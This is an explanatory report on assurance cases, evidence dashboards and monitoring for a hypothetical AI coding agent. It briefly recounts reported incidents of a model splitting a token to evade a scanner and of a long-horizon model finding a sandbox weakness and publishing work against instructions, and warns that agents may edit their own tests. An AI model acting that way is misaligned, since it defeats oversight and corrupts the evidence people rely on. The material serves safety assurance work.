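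Describing confidence in words carries risks, and so does relying on numbers. Bloomfield and Rushby cite the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba, when decision-makers interpreted the phrase "fair chance" differently. They also cite the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Engineers had serious concerns about how rubber seals would behave in the cold, but managers relied on numerical risk estimates that were far too optimistic. A reviewer can reduce both risks by giving a range and naming the main doubts behind it.

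### Removing doubts instead of measuring them

The main alternative to calculating confidence is to look for defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt a case, and deal with each one. Assurance 2.0 gives this priority over any calculation. Until somebody resolves a defeater, the affected claim and every claim above it count as unsupported, and any confidence figures for those claims are meaningless.

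In the assessment of the coding agent, the side-claim that the three risk dimensions cover the ways the agent could do serious harm is false, because none of them covers insecure code. The reviewer's 77% figure should therefore never have reached the people deciding on release. The developer has to add a dimension for insecure code and test the agent on it, or change the agent or its use so that the omission no longer matters.

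Barrett and colleagues recommend searching for defeaters in three rounds. The team that wrote the case goes first, for example by imagining that the case has failed and asking why. Colleagues who didn't work on it go next, followed by outside reviewers. Their checklist includes circular reasoning, words that change meaning between claims, threats that could change after release, and biases such as overconfidence. In one example they cite, external reviewers of a missile defence system found a risk of accidental launch. A reviewer said this was partly because the outsiders weren't strongly biased towards confirming that the system was safe.

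Bloomfield and Rushby suggest writing a countercase, which is an assurance case for the opposite of the top claim. Someone would use the best evidence available to try to argue that the coding agent is unsafe. If the argument is convincing, the original case needs work. If it fails, the reasons it failed may belong in the original case.

A developer with many defeaters has to choose which to investigate first. Barrett and colleagues start with those that challenge the logic of the argument, followed by those that would force the widest changes to the argument or the system. They rank the rest with a score:

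score = (w₁ × probability + w₂ × impact) / (w₃ × effort)

Probability is the chance that the doubt turns out to be justified. Impact is how much confidence in the top claim would rise if the developer refuted the doubt. Effort is the relative cost of investigating it, and the w's are weights. Barrett and colleagues apply the score to two doubts about the seven-day shutdown claim, with invented values and all weights set to 1:

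| Defeater | Probability | Impact | Effort | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New kinds of attack have gone undetected for weeks | 0.75 | 0.08 | 0.6 | 1.38 |
| Staff under pressure have ignored the shutdown procedure | 0.65 | 0.03 | 0.8 | 0.85 |

With equal weights, impact hardly affects the score, because its values are much smaller than the probabilities. Suppose one doubt has a probability of 0.8 and an impact of 0.01, while another has a probability of 0.2 and an impact of 0.5. If both need an effort of 0.5, the trivial doubt scores 1.62 and the serious one 1.40. Raising the weight on impact to 10 reverses the order. Barrett and colleagues recommend checking how sensitive the ranking is to the weights.

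The ranking still depends on subjective probabilities, and its impact values come from the product method. But a bad estimate only makes the developer investigate doubts in the wrong order, while a bad overall confidence figure could lead it to release an unsafe system. This holds only if the developer resolves every doubt before release, not just the high-scoring ones.

Bloomfield and Rushby call a belief indefeasible when people have dealt with every doubt they identified and no credible doubt remains that would change the conclusion. Nobody can count the doubts that no one has thought of, so judging that no credible doubt remains is itself a statement of confidence without a number. It's also unclear how much confidence resolving a doubt should add. Barrett and colleagues leave open whether refuting a defeater makes a case stronger than it was before anyone raised the doubt, or only restores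 the earlier level of confidence.

Some doubts remain after every investigation, and somebody has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. For frontier AI, that decision can become circular. The template by Goemans and colleagues relies on monitoring to catch attacks that nobody has imagined. If monitoring might detect such attacks too late, the developer has to estimate the harm from late detection, but it can't say much about them in advance. Barrett and colleagues suggest emphasising resilience more, and arguing that the harm would stay tolerable even if an unforeseen attack succeeded.

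## What should a dashboard show, and when should a status lapse?

A dashboard should show the status of each claim and let the reader open the record behind it. The status should lapse when the system, the test or the conditions of use have changed so much that the old result no longer describes what people are using.

### What stands behind a coloured cell

For the coding agent's prompt injection claim, the record behind the green cell might look like this. The dates and version numbers are invented.

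| Field | Entry for prompt injection |
|---|---|
| Claim | At most 1% of hostile instructions hidden in data succeed |
| Counts | 0 successes in 300 tests |
| Upper confidence bound | 0.99% (one-sided, 95% confidence) |
| Threshold | 1%, set on 12 October 2026, before testing |
| Configuration tested | Model build 4.2, system prompt 17, permission check 2.1, memory empty at the start of each test |
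| Dates | Tested on 2 November 2026, review by 31 January 2027 |
| Tester | The team that built the agent |
| Owner | The head of developer tools |

The counts show that the claim passed by one test. The date beside the threshold shows that nobody moved it after seeing the results. The note about memory shows that the tests couldn't have found an attack that plants an instruction in the agent's notes to take effect later. The tester's identity matters because, under Srivastava's R-BED procedure, the builders' own evidence isn't enough by itself for severe harms. If an injection could leak customers' data, the company therefore couldn't rely on this green cell. The owner has to act when the review date passes.

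The configuration is easy to record badly, because a product name may not identify a single system. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) describes new versions of the models GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna for ChatGPT. Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, kept using the July versions under the same names. A company that recorded only "GPT-5.6 Sol" couldn't tell which version its results applied to.

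The record should also include the test settings. OpenAI ran the safety tests for that release at the lowest reasoning setting it offers, because most people use the models that way, and ran the capability tests at the highest. The published safety scores may therefore not apply to a coding agent that runs the same model at a high reasoning setting.

A coding agent must not be able to edit the record of its own tests. Dykstra (2026), in *Accountable partial understanding*, warns that a coding agent may update tests along with the code they check. If it also summarises the results and certifies that they suffice, the company has only the agent's own claim that the work is sound. Since editing files is part of the agent's job, the developer should keep the test cases, the logs and the dashboard's data where the agent has no write permission.

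### Why "unresolved" needs its own colour

Suppose the developer has added a row for insecure code but hasn't tested it yet. A dashboard coloured by pass rate would look like this:

| Risk dimension | Pass rate | Colour |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 99.7% | Green |
| Prompt injection | 100% | Green |
| Unauthorised actions | 100% | Green |
| Insecure code | No data | Blank |

Here is the same evidence coloured by claim status:

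| Risk dimension | Failures | Upper bound | Status | Colour | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 3 in 1,000 | 0.77% | Supported | Green | Review by 31 January |
| Prompt injection | 0 in 300 | 0.99% | Supported | Green | Review by 31 January |
| Unauthorised actions | 0 in 100 | 2.95% | Unresolved | Grey | Run 199 more tests |
| Insecure code | No tests | None | Unresolved | Grey | Write a claim and a test |

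If the dashboard had only red and green, the developer would have to choose one for unauthorised actions. Executives would take green to mean that the agent stays within its permissions, which nobody has shown. If the status were red, engineers would look for a fault that nobody has observed, when the agent may only need more tests. Amber could also mislead, because readers usually take it to mean a moderate problem, and the true failure rate here could be anything from zero to almost 3%.

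People may skip grey cells as unimportant, so the developer can put unresolved rows at the top and print the next step beside them. "Not applicable" should look different from "unresolved", for example by appearing as a dash that links to the written reason. Printing the status as a word also helps readers who can't tell red from green.

### Showing the case to executives

The people who decide on a release may have little technical background. Barrett and colleagues recommend giving them a diagram that separately shows the quality of the evidence, the quality of the argument, the degree of scientific agreement, and any calculated confidence. High scientific agreement requires assessment by parties with different incentives, such as the developer and regulators.

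Keeping the four separate is useful for the coding agent. Its evidence is good on two dimensions, but the argument was weak until somebody noticed that it left out insecure code, and nobody outside the company has reviewed anything. A single colour for the whole case would hide which of these needs work. The calculated confidence in Barrett and colleagues' example diagram is low, and they expect a realistic cyber case might look the same. They think an executive would be right to ask questions about it.

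They also recommend negative framing, which means stating the chance that something goes wrong. Patients are more likely to accept a drug when told it has a 90% chance of no side effects than when told it has a 10% chance of side effects. The upper confidence bound is already framed negatively, and "up to 1 in 100 hostile instructions could succeed" is much less reassuring than "the agent passed every test". Negative framing can also make readers too cautious, so it would be fairer to print the test counts next to the bound.

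A dashboard should define the terms it displays. An executive who reads "no unacceptable risk" should be able to see what the system includes and how much harm counts as unacceptable, for example a stated probability of losing more than a stated sum. Where possible, Barrett and colleagues would show a curve of possible losses instead of a single figure, though they acknowledge that their own analysis couldn't produce such a curve.

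The display can also include a signed statement from the evaluator, an idea Barrett and colleagues take from Bloomfield and Rushby. The evaluator states that the reasoning from evidence to claim is clear, describes the doubts they explored, and names the evidence that would disprove the claim. The signature makes one person answerable for the judgement behind the colours, which would otherwise look like a fact.

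A display may not work for its users even if its designers understand it. Barrett and colleagues recommend randomised trials or usability studies that keep the designers out of the feedback rounds. The coding agent's developer could show the pass-rate table to half of a group of managers and the status table to the other half, then ask both halves which dimension needs more work.

Dashboard readers need different information. According to Dykstra, an operator has to know whether the agent is currently within its authority and how to stop it, and an auditor has to know who accepted the remaining uncertainty. An executive needs to know which unknowns the company is accepting. The developer can build each reader's view from the same records, which keeps the views from contradicting one another.

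### What public displays measure

Organisations already publish displays of this kind, and their figures measure quite different things.

OpenAI's *Safety evaluations hub* (2025) lets readers compare the company's models on four types of test: disallowed content, jailbreaks, factual errors, and whether a model follows the right instructions when several conflict. The "not_unsafe" score measures how often a model avoids output that breaks OpenAI's policies, and "not_overrefuse" measures how often it answers harmless requests. Readers need both, because a model that refused everything would get a perfect score on the first. A jailbreak score called "goodness@0.1" measures a model's safety against the most effective 10% of attack techniques for each prompt. With 30 techniques, it would reflect only the three that worked best.

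These figures measure how a model behaves on OpenAI's test prompts. They are relevant to safety, but they don't measure how safe a system is in use or show how complete the evidence is. OpenAI calls the results a snapshot and a subset of its tests.

It's unclear whether OpenAI still updates the hub. Engadget's *OpenAI promises greater transparency on model hallucinations and harmful content* said at the hub's launch that the company should update it regularly, and OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) still listed it. Newer results appear in system cards on a separate page, OpenAI's *Deployment safety*, which includes updates from October 2026. Someone relying on the hub might not realise that OpenAI was publishing elsewhere.

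The August card for GPT-5.6 also uses "not_unsafe", but on prompts built from cases that earlier models handled badly, so OpenAI warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary traffic. OpenAI also ran these tests without ChatGPT's safeguards, so the scores describe the model rather than the configured system. It says scores from older cards generally aren't comparable, because its policies, graders and datasets change. A dashboard that plotted scores from successive cards as one line could therefore show a trend caused entirely by changes in the tests.

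The Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance (TEA) platform, an open-source tool, displays the argument itself as a tree of claims and evidence that teams build together. Keane, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity*, apply TEA to a digital twin, a computer model of UK airspace that they use to train and test AI air traffic controllers. Their top claim is that the twin has "sufficient fidelity and accuracy for its intended uses". Accuracy is how closely the twin matches real data, such as recorded flight paths, and fidelity is how realistically it represents the airspace.

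Keane and colleagues left safety out of the tree because the twin is for research and training and doesn't control real aircraft. The case is also unfinished. They don't yet claim that the twin meets its goal, and they describe the case as a map of the evidence they have to produce and the thresholds that evidence must meet. In their definition of fidelity, "completeness" means that the twin represents every relevant part of the airspace, not that the assurance case is finished. Each claim in such a display needs a status, because a reader who saw a well-drawn tree could easily mistake a plan for a result.

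Aurora, which develops self-driving trucks, reported a single percentage called the Autonomy Readiness Measure while it prepared for its first driverless route. The company defined it as a weighted measure of completeness across all the claims in its safety case for that route. A value of 97% means that the case is 97% complete by that weighting, not that the truck is 97% safe or has a 3% chance of crashing.

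The percentage of claims finished doesn't show how much the unfinished ones matter. If a developer has finished 97 of the 100 equally weighted claims in an assurance case, the last three might concern paperwork or whether a self-driving truck stops for pedestrians. Weights help only if they reflect how much harm each claim prevents. The percentage can also fall because the developer has learned something. If engineers discover a new hazard and add ten claims, the figure drops from 97% to 88% (97 of 110), although the case is now better. A company that reports this figure to investors has a reason not to add those claims.

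### How long evidence lasts

All of these displays show a status at one moment, and somebody has to decide how long that status remains valid. Srivastava proposes an Evidence Validity Register, which attaches dates and dependencies to each item of evidence. An entry records much of the basis for the coloured cell, along with the events that would invalidate the evidence, the retesting those events would require, and the release decisions that rely on the evidence.

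The register gives evidence a review-by date and, optionally, a hard expiry date. After the review-by date, a person has to confirm that the evidence still holds. After the hard expiry date, the evidence can't support any claim. A release authorisation can't outlast the earliest hard expiry date among the evidence it depends on. If the coding agent's injection evidence expires on 31 January and its harmful-request evidence on 15 December, the authorisation ends on 15 December at the latest.

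How often to check depends on what could go wrong. Srivastava sorts each way that harm could arise into one of four monitoring tiers, using the severity of the harm, how widely it could spread, the evidence about safeguards, whether the other evidence is current, and how fast staff would detect a problem. Three of the tiers could apply to unauthorised actions by the coding agent:

| Situation | Tier | Automatic check | Human review | Safeguard retest | Longest authorisation |
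|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could permanently delete customer data, and nobody has shown that the permission check works | 1 | Daily | Weekly | Monthly | 90 days |
| Same harm, but with a verified check, current evidence and fast detection | 2 | Daily | Monthly | Quarterly | 180 days |
| Worst outcome is an edit in a few projects that a programmer can easily undo | 4 | Monthly | Yearly | Yearly | 365 days |

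An automatic check shows whether a measurement has crossed a preset limit. It doesn't show that the safeguards work, so in the retest testers also have to force failures and see whether the safeguards stop them. Srivastava offers the intervals as illustrative defaults, and no data support choosing 90 days over 60 or 120.

### What a change to the system invalidates

Dates don't help if the supplier replaces the model a week after testing. The simplest rule would be that any change cancels all the evidence. But if the company edits the agent's prompt every week and a full round of tests takes a month, no claim would ever be supported. Srivastava makes the effect proportional. For each piece of evidence, the developer declares which components it depends on and whether the dependency is critical, relevant or peripheral. The effect of a change then follows from a table:

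| Declared dependency | Patch | Minor change | Major change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Review | Retest | Invalid |
| Relevant | No effect | Review | Retest |
| Peripheral | No effect | No effect | Review |

"Review" means a person confirms the evidence still holds. "Retest" means the evidence can support the existing authorisation until a stated deadline, but can't support a new decision or give the agent more authority. When evidence becomes invalid, the claims that rely on it go back to unresolved.

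In Srivastava's hypothetical example of a refund agent, a patch to the system prompt affected none of the four evidence records. A major model change invalidated one record, triggered retesting for another and review for a third, and didn't affect the fourth because it didn't depend on the model.

Now suppose the coding agent's supplier releases a major update to the language model. Suppose also that the developer has sent 300 forbidden commands directly to the permission check since the earlier tests, and the check refused them all.

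| Evidence | Dependency on the model | Effect | Claim before | Claim after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 failures in 1,000 harmful requests | Critical | Invalid | Supported | Unresolved |
| 0 failures in 300 injections | Critical | Invalid | Supported | Unresolved |
| 0 failures in 100 ordinary tasks | Critical | Invalid | Unresolved | Unresolved |
| 0 failures in 300 direct tests of the permission check | Relevant | Retest | Supported | Supported until the retest deadline |

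Both green risk dimensions turn grey, though nobody has seen the new model fail, because the claims are about the agent that people will use and nobody has tested that agent. The new model probably resembles the old one, so the developer could use the old results as a reason to expect good new ones, but the claims still need new tests. The register is most useful before the switch. If the supplier still offers the old model, the developer can look up what would lapse, rerun the relevant tests on the new model, and switch when the results are in.

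The last row depends on the developer judging correctly whether the permission check depends on the model. A safeguard can become weaker without changing if the model becomes better at getting round it. The developer might easily have missed this and declared no dependency, because the check is an ordinary program and the update doesn't change its code. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a scanner that blocked one of the company's models because its command contained an authentication token, a string that works like a password. The model then split the token into two pieces and joined them when the program ran, so the scanner never received the whole string.

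Srivastava considers an undeclared dependency a defect in the record, not a safe default. If a record declares no dependencies, any change larger than a patch sends it for retesting. This rule wouldn't catch a record that lists some dependencies but omits the important one.

Classifying changes by size also leaves room for judgement. A developer under pressure to release could call a new model a minor change and keep its green cells until the retest deadline. Small changes can also add up. A patch to the prompt doesn't affect the status of the injection evidence, even if the prompt is listed as relevant to it, so the developer could rewrite the whole prompt over 50 patches while the cell stayed green. Srivastava doesn't model this, but advises organisations to limit accumulated changes. The coding agent's developer could, for example, treat every tenth patch as a major change.

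The register is a proposal with a demonstration script, and nobody has tested whether teams can maintain one at scale. When evidence behind an authorisation lapses, the register flags the need for a review, but the person responsible decides whether to keep the system running, restrict it or stop it.

### Data from operation

A register records only the changes that somebody enters. It won't reveal that an assumption was wrong from the start, or that attackers have become more active. UL 4600, a safety standard for driverless vehicles and other autonomous products, addresses this with safety performance indicators, each of which ties a claim in the safety case to a measurement and a threshold. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is in doubt even if nobody has been hurt, and the developer has to investigate and correct the case or the system.

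Such an indicator differs from an ordinary statistic because it is tied to a claim. A truck's operator may want to know its average speed, but no claim fails when that speed changes. One indicator is how often the truck follows another vehicle more closely than its safety case allows, because each instance counts against a claim.

The coding agent's developer could start with these:

| Claim or assumption | Measurement | Threshold |
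|---|---|---|
| The agent exceeds its permissions in at most 1% of tasks | Server's record of executed commands | 10 failures in a block of 500 tasks |
| The agent meets about 1,000 hostile instructions a year | Estimate from a sample of the data it reads | More than 20 a week |
| The test tasks resemble real ones | Share of real tasks in programming languages that the tests left out | More than 5% |

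Ten failures in 500 tasks would refute the first claim, because the lower confidence bound would be about 1.1%. If one failure could delete customer data, the developer should investigate the first failure rather than wait for ten.

The second indicator shows whether the 1% limit is still strict enough. That limit suits about 1,000 hostile instructions a year, by the earlier calculation from tolerable losses, and is too lax for many more. If the indicator crosses its threshold, the prompt injection cell should turn grey, even though the agent hasn't changed and has never failed an injection test.

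Operational data are only as reliable as the method used to collect them. If the untested monitor raises no alerts for a month, the agent may have behaved well or the monitor may have missed everything. Srivastava treats the absence of signals from an unmonitored route to harm as unresolved, and it makes sense to treat an absence of alerts from an untested monitor the same way.

Someone also has to act on the signal in time. Suppose the monitor detects 90% of leaks, staff respond in time to half of those, and 80% of those timely responses contain the leak. Overall, 36% of leaks are contained (0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8). Improving detection to 100% would raise this only to 40%, while responding in time to 90% of detected leaks would raise it to 65%. A dashboard that shows only the detection rate would lead the developer to prioritise the less useful improvement.

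Test results and operational data can conflict. In simulated conversations about self-harm, the August version of GPT-5.6 Sol did significantly worse than the previous ChatGPT model, but OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable responses in an online trial. The simulations used adversarial users, who may be rare in practice, and this could explain the difference. Alternatively, the online trial may have missed a real increase. OpenAI released the model and said it would investigate. A dashboard should show both results until somebody has explained the difference, because either one alone would mislead readers about how much is known.

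### A model that outgrew its tests

In July 2026, OpenAI reported that it had paused internal use of a model because of failures that its existing tests had missed. The company had designed the model to work alone for very long periods, and the model had disproved a well-known mathematical conjecture.

Its persistence caused trouble elsewhere. Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way round it. In one evaluation, its task was to improve a public benchmark for training small language models and post the results only to Slack, the company's messaging service. The model instead followed the benchmark's instructions to submit results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, then published its work. OpenAI soon closed the submission, but other participants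 had already seen the method and used it.

The earlier tests may have been sound. A claim such as "the model stays inside its sandbox" could have been well supported for tasks that take a few minutes, because a model that gives up quickly won't spend an hour searching for a weakness. If the record had listed task length as a condition of the result, a reader could have seen that the green cell didn't cover longer tasks.

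OpenAI built new tests from the incidents and trained the model to remember its instructions over long tasks. It also added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can pause the session. The company then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed low in severity. It restored limited access, and in July it reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks since then.

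The published account supports a cautious status for the repaired system. OpenAI gave no counts or thresholds for the replay, so an outsider can't calculate a bound. Its own staff built the safeguards and, as far as the account shows, judged the severity of the cases the safeguards missed. One of the "low-severity" cases was a command to kill every process the model had permission to stop in its computing environment. The command timed out before it took effect. Tests built from known incidents are also better at showing that old failures won't recur than at finding new ones.

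OpenAI found the failures during the limited release because it had restricted access and was monitoring use, and it could withdraw the model quickly. A status that depends on monitored use should therefore lapse if the monitoring stops or many more people get access.

### When the test itself fails

A status can also lapse even when the system and its use stay the same. Developers long compared models using SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems from real software projects. Software marks each answer by running test cases on the model's code. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit and said the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* reports the company's reasons.

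OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed. At least 82 of them (59.4%) had flawed test cases that rejected correct answers. The audit also found that frontier models had seen some of the problems during training.

Flawed test cases make a model look worse than it is, and familiar problems make it look better. The 82 problems are about 16% of the set, but adding 16 points to a published score wouldn't correct it, because the effect of the training data is unknown and probably differs between models.

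Flaws in a programming test affect claims differently. If a model remembered answers, a company advertising its programming ability may have overstated it. A developer arguing that its model is too weak at programming to be dangerous may have underestimated the model, since some of the answers marked as failures may have been correct. The dashboard should return both claims to "unresolved".

Srivastava's list of components includes models, prompts, tools, permissions and monitoring, but not tests or graders. Each record points to its supporting test, so a developer could still find every claim that relied on a withdrawn benchmark. Declaring the test set and the grader as critical dependencies from the start would be safer, because a major fault in either would then invalidate the evidence under the same rule as a new model.

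A test can become less useful without being faulty. OpenAI calls a test saturated when it no longer shows meaningful differences between models. Before GPT-5.6, the company had already introduced a harder set of prompts because its standard tests had become relatively saturated. A saturated test is no longer useful for claiming that a new version is safer than the last, though it doesn't necessarily invalidate a claim that a model meets a fixed threshold.

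### Does the dashboard notice?

News that a test is flawed has to reach every dashboard that uses the test. Epoch AI, which tracks AI benchmarks, rated SWE-bench Verified "Flawed" on 3 September 2026, more than six months after OpenAI's announcement. Dykstra calls the time an organisation takes to recognise that its earlier understanding no longer applies "invalidation latency", and proposes measuring it by making deliberate changes. A second measure, "evidence linkage", is whether each claim behind an action can be traced to inspectable evidence, stated assumptions and a responsible person.

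The coding agent's developer could check both in an afternoon. To check linkage, someone outside the team picks a green cell and tries to find the logs of the 300 injection tests, the exact prompt used and the owner's name. To measure latency, an engineer widens the agent's permissions in a copy of the system, or disconnects the log that feeds one of the indicators, and times how long the affected cells take to turn grey. If they take four days, programmers could use a changed agent for that long while the dashboard still showed the old agent's results.

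## Do structured cases lead to better safety decisions?

Nobody appears to have shown that structured cases lead to better safety decisions. Buhl and colleagues wrote in 2024 that there was little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners consider them effective and the UK recognises them as best practice. The coding agent's developer must now maintain a tree of claims, a register and a dashboard. Its reasons for thinking this worthwhile are mostly arguments rather than measurements, and critics dispute them.

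### How a written argument could help

The main argument for structured cases, which AISI also makes, is that explicit reasoning exposes gaps and gives outsiders something specific to challenge. The coding agent's first results table had three rows but didn't include the claim that they covered every serious harm. A safety case has to include that claim, and a reviewer who reads it is likely to ask what else could go wrong, and may think of insecure code.

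Buhl and colleagues expect a written argument to help with disagreements too. If the company's security team wants to block the agent and the product team wants to release it, the tree may show that both teams accept the same test results and disagree only about whether the attacks were realistic. They can then investigate that question. The tree also shows which claims are in doubt if a safeguard stops working. Managers who don't know the system well can see whether it is safe and under what conditions.

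A developer preparing a safety case has to pay for a reasonably high standard of risk management, which gives the case its content, and for staff to keep records and turn them into an argument. A company that already manages its risks well pays mainly for the records and writing, which templates can make cheaper.

For a regulator, the usual alternative is to write specific rules. Buhl and colleagues compare the two approaches:

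| | Specific rules | Safety cases |
|---|---|---|
| New safety methods | Rules go out of date and may be hard to change | Developers can use whatever methods suit the system |
| Who works out what is adequate | The regulator | The developer, which usually knows more |
| Scrutiny by outsiders | Easier, because rules are public and fairly short | Harder, because cases may be long, technical and partly secret |
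| Consistency | High | Depends on the regulator's judgement |
| Developer's cost of showing compliance | Often lower | Often higher |

They favour safety cases where experts can't say which precautions work, rules are slow to change, developers know far more than the regulator, and a few rich companies do the risky work. They think most of these conditions probably hold for frontier AI. But officials who know too little to write a good rule may also fail to notice a bad safety case. Buhl and colleagues suggest that regulators could start by requiring developers to submit cases, without taking the power to block releases. Officials would then get practice at reviewing cases while their mistakes mattered less.

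### Arguing for the conclusion you want

The best-known objection to safety cases comes from Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she argues that they encourage confirmation bias, because people who have to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and to read ambiguous evidence in its favour. She prefers the traditional approach of system safety engineering, in which engineers look for ways a system could be unsafe.

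A tester's task can change what they find. A tester asked to show that the coding agent resists prompt injection can stop after 299 tests without a successful injection. A tester asked to break the agent will keep changing the attack, and might think of hiding an instruction in the agent's notes. Both could report their work honestly, even if the first tester never mentions attacks through the notes.

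Defenders of safety cases can cite the developer's burden of proof and Assurance 2.0's defeaters and countercases, which are close to what Leveson wants. How well these protections work depends on who carries them out. A team with a release date may write a weak countercase against its own product, and outside reviewers who start from a polished argument may struggle to see what it omits. Asking reviewers to list the hazards before they read the case would probably help.

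Feakins and colleagues describe a related worry from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, who they say thinks that safety cases for frontier AI have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. They reply that a safety case is supposed to be a way of collecting evidence about risk throughout development, and that Greenblatt's objection applies to cases that a developer writes at the end to justify a decision. This is a fair defence of the method as its textbooks describe it, but it doesn't show how often people use it that way.

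### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod maritime patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. The defence company BAE Systems had recently prepared a safety case for the Nimrod fleet, and the Ministry of Defence had accepted it.

The Nimrod Review (2009), an investigation for the British government by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that escaped fuel had most probably ignited on a hot pipe, a danger that had been part of the design for decades. Preparing the safety case had been the best opportunity to find it. But the people involved assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for more than 30 years, and treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm this. BAE Systems left about 40% of the hazards "open" and about 30% "unclassified", so most of the case was unresolved,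 in the sense used for the coding agent. The case was still accepted as enough for the aircraft to keep flying.

Safety engineers call this "paper safety". It is a serious objection, because a bad safety case can do more harm than having none. People could assume from the case that someone had checked the fuel system, when otherwise they might have asked.

Haddon-Cave thought that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss. He recommended making safety cases shorter, easier to understand and less dependent on outside contractors, and renaming them "risk cases" to change what their writers thought they were for. Feakins and colleagues note that the ministry later reviewed risk cases and rejected them.

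The Nimrod accident shows a mistake that a company can look for in its own process, though one accident can't show how often safety cases fail or whether specific rules would have done better. If the coding agent's dashboard has grey rows and the company releases the agent without anyone explaining them, it is probably producing paper safety. A rule like R-BED's, which blocks deployment while a claim about a high-consequence harm is unresolved, would have stopped a case like the Nimrod's if people had applied it.

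A case can also be sound when it is written and then go unread. Feakins and colleagues discuss a criticism by Bowen and colleagues, who argue that under the ministry's 1997 standards an evaluator only had to confirm one compelling safety case, after which testing could stop. Feakins and colleagues consider this a misreading, since the ministry expects people to keep reassessing military equipment until it leaves service. But they also cite Tim Kelly, a leading safety case researcher, who complained in 2008 about "safety case shelf-ware", so practice evidently didn't always match the requirement.

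### Do AI safety cases keep the parts that matter?

Feakins and colleagues argue that the use of safety cases in other industries is a reason to try them for AI only if the AI versions keep the methods that those industries rely on, and that so far they mostly haven't. Besides their complaint that AI cases argue from tests of a finished system, they have several others:

- **Separate stages.** Joshua Clymer and his co-authors deal specifically with deployment decisions, and a later paper by Hilton and colleagues proposes separate cases for stages such as pretraining. Feakins and colleagues think this hides how one stage affects another. For example, if a developer leaves chemical weapons research in the training data, the safeguards at release have to be stronger.
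- **Organisation.** Hilton and colleagues imply that arguments about a developer's safety culture are relevant only to low-capability systems. Feakins and colleagues argue that a more capable system needs a more careful organisation around it.
- **Severity first.** Several AI papers consider only catastrophes, such as harm costing billions of dollars or thousands of lives. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a model that pursues the wrong goal becomes a hazard only when the damage reaches that level. Safety engineers normally identify a hazard first and then judge how bad it could be.
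- **Fixed standards.** One paper proposes turning successful safety case arguments into hard standards. This would remove the flexibility that led regulators to adopt safety cases in the first place.

Their alternative is to start with risk management and write the safety case as that work proceeds. Engineers identify a hazard and try to eliminate it. If they can't, they make it less likely or less severe. A named risk owner then decides whether to accept the remaining risk, and the safety case records the reasoning at each step.

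Feakins and colleagues illustrate this with a model that might help someone make chemical or biological weapons. The developer can't remove every relevant text from the training data because there is too much data. It can use human feedback to train the model to refuse dangerous requests, but that training is imperfect, so the developer also trains the model to reason about safety rules before answering. Training on human feedback can also make a model more likely to flatter its users, and the risk owner has to decide whether to accept that side effect.

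For example, suppose the hazard is that the coding agent permanently deletes customer data. The first question is whether the agent needs access to the customer database. If it doesn't, the developer can remove the access and no longer needs hundreds of tests to estimate how often the agent would misuse it. If the agent does need access, hourly backups would make a deletion less severe, and the permission check would make one less likely. A developer who begins with a finished agent and a set of test results may never ask whether the agent needs the access.

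British safety law requires the owner of a risk to make it "as low as reasonably practicable", which means adding precautions until the cost of another would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit. If backups cost a company $10,000 a year and prevent an expected $8,000 of losses, it should probably still pay for them, because the cost is only slightly more than the benefit. It could refuse a precaution that cost $500,000 for the same benefit.

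Feakins and colleagues also want to apply this rule to catastrophic AI risks, where it works less well. They observe that an existential catastrophe would appear to be infinitely severe. If so, no precaution could be disproportionately expensive, and the rule would require every available one, including not building the system. A developer would need another way to decide how much risk is tolerable.

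The rest of the alternative is also untested for frontier AI. Feakins and colleagues sketch a sample argument for two hazardous events, weapons capabilities and deceptive alignment (a model that hides its real aims), with controls during development, at deployment and afterwards. Its evidence comes from published research, not from a single system that a developer has taken through the whole process. They acknowledge that many quantitative methods from older industries may not transfer, and that frontier AI lacks the industry standards from which engineers elsewhere derive their safety requirements. According to thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a standards body by early 2027, which might eventually supply such standards.

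The argument from other industries is also incomplete, because copying their methods more faithfully doesn't guarantee a benefit if there is little evidence that safety cases made those industries safer. The stronger reason to adopt the alternative is that developers look for hazards while they can still easily change the design. Companies that buy a finished model can only do this for the parts they build themselves.

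### What have studies measured?

A safety case can expose a gap only if somebody reads it closely. *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) notes that a case for an air traffic control system can exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents. Reviewers may have to search all of this to find the argument, and some end up checking the presentation instead of the reasoning. Reviewers also usually know less about the system than the people who wrote the case.

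The Goal Structuring Notation standard uses a four-stage review that Kelly proposed. Reviewers first work out what the argument is, then check that the author used the notation correctly, then check that the argument contains enough detail for a reader to understand it, and finally try to defeat it. The coding agent's original tree could have passed the first three stages. Its missing claim about insecure code would have come up in the fourth, the stage a tired reviewer is most likely to rush.

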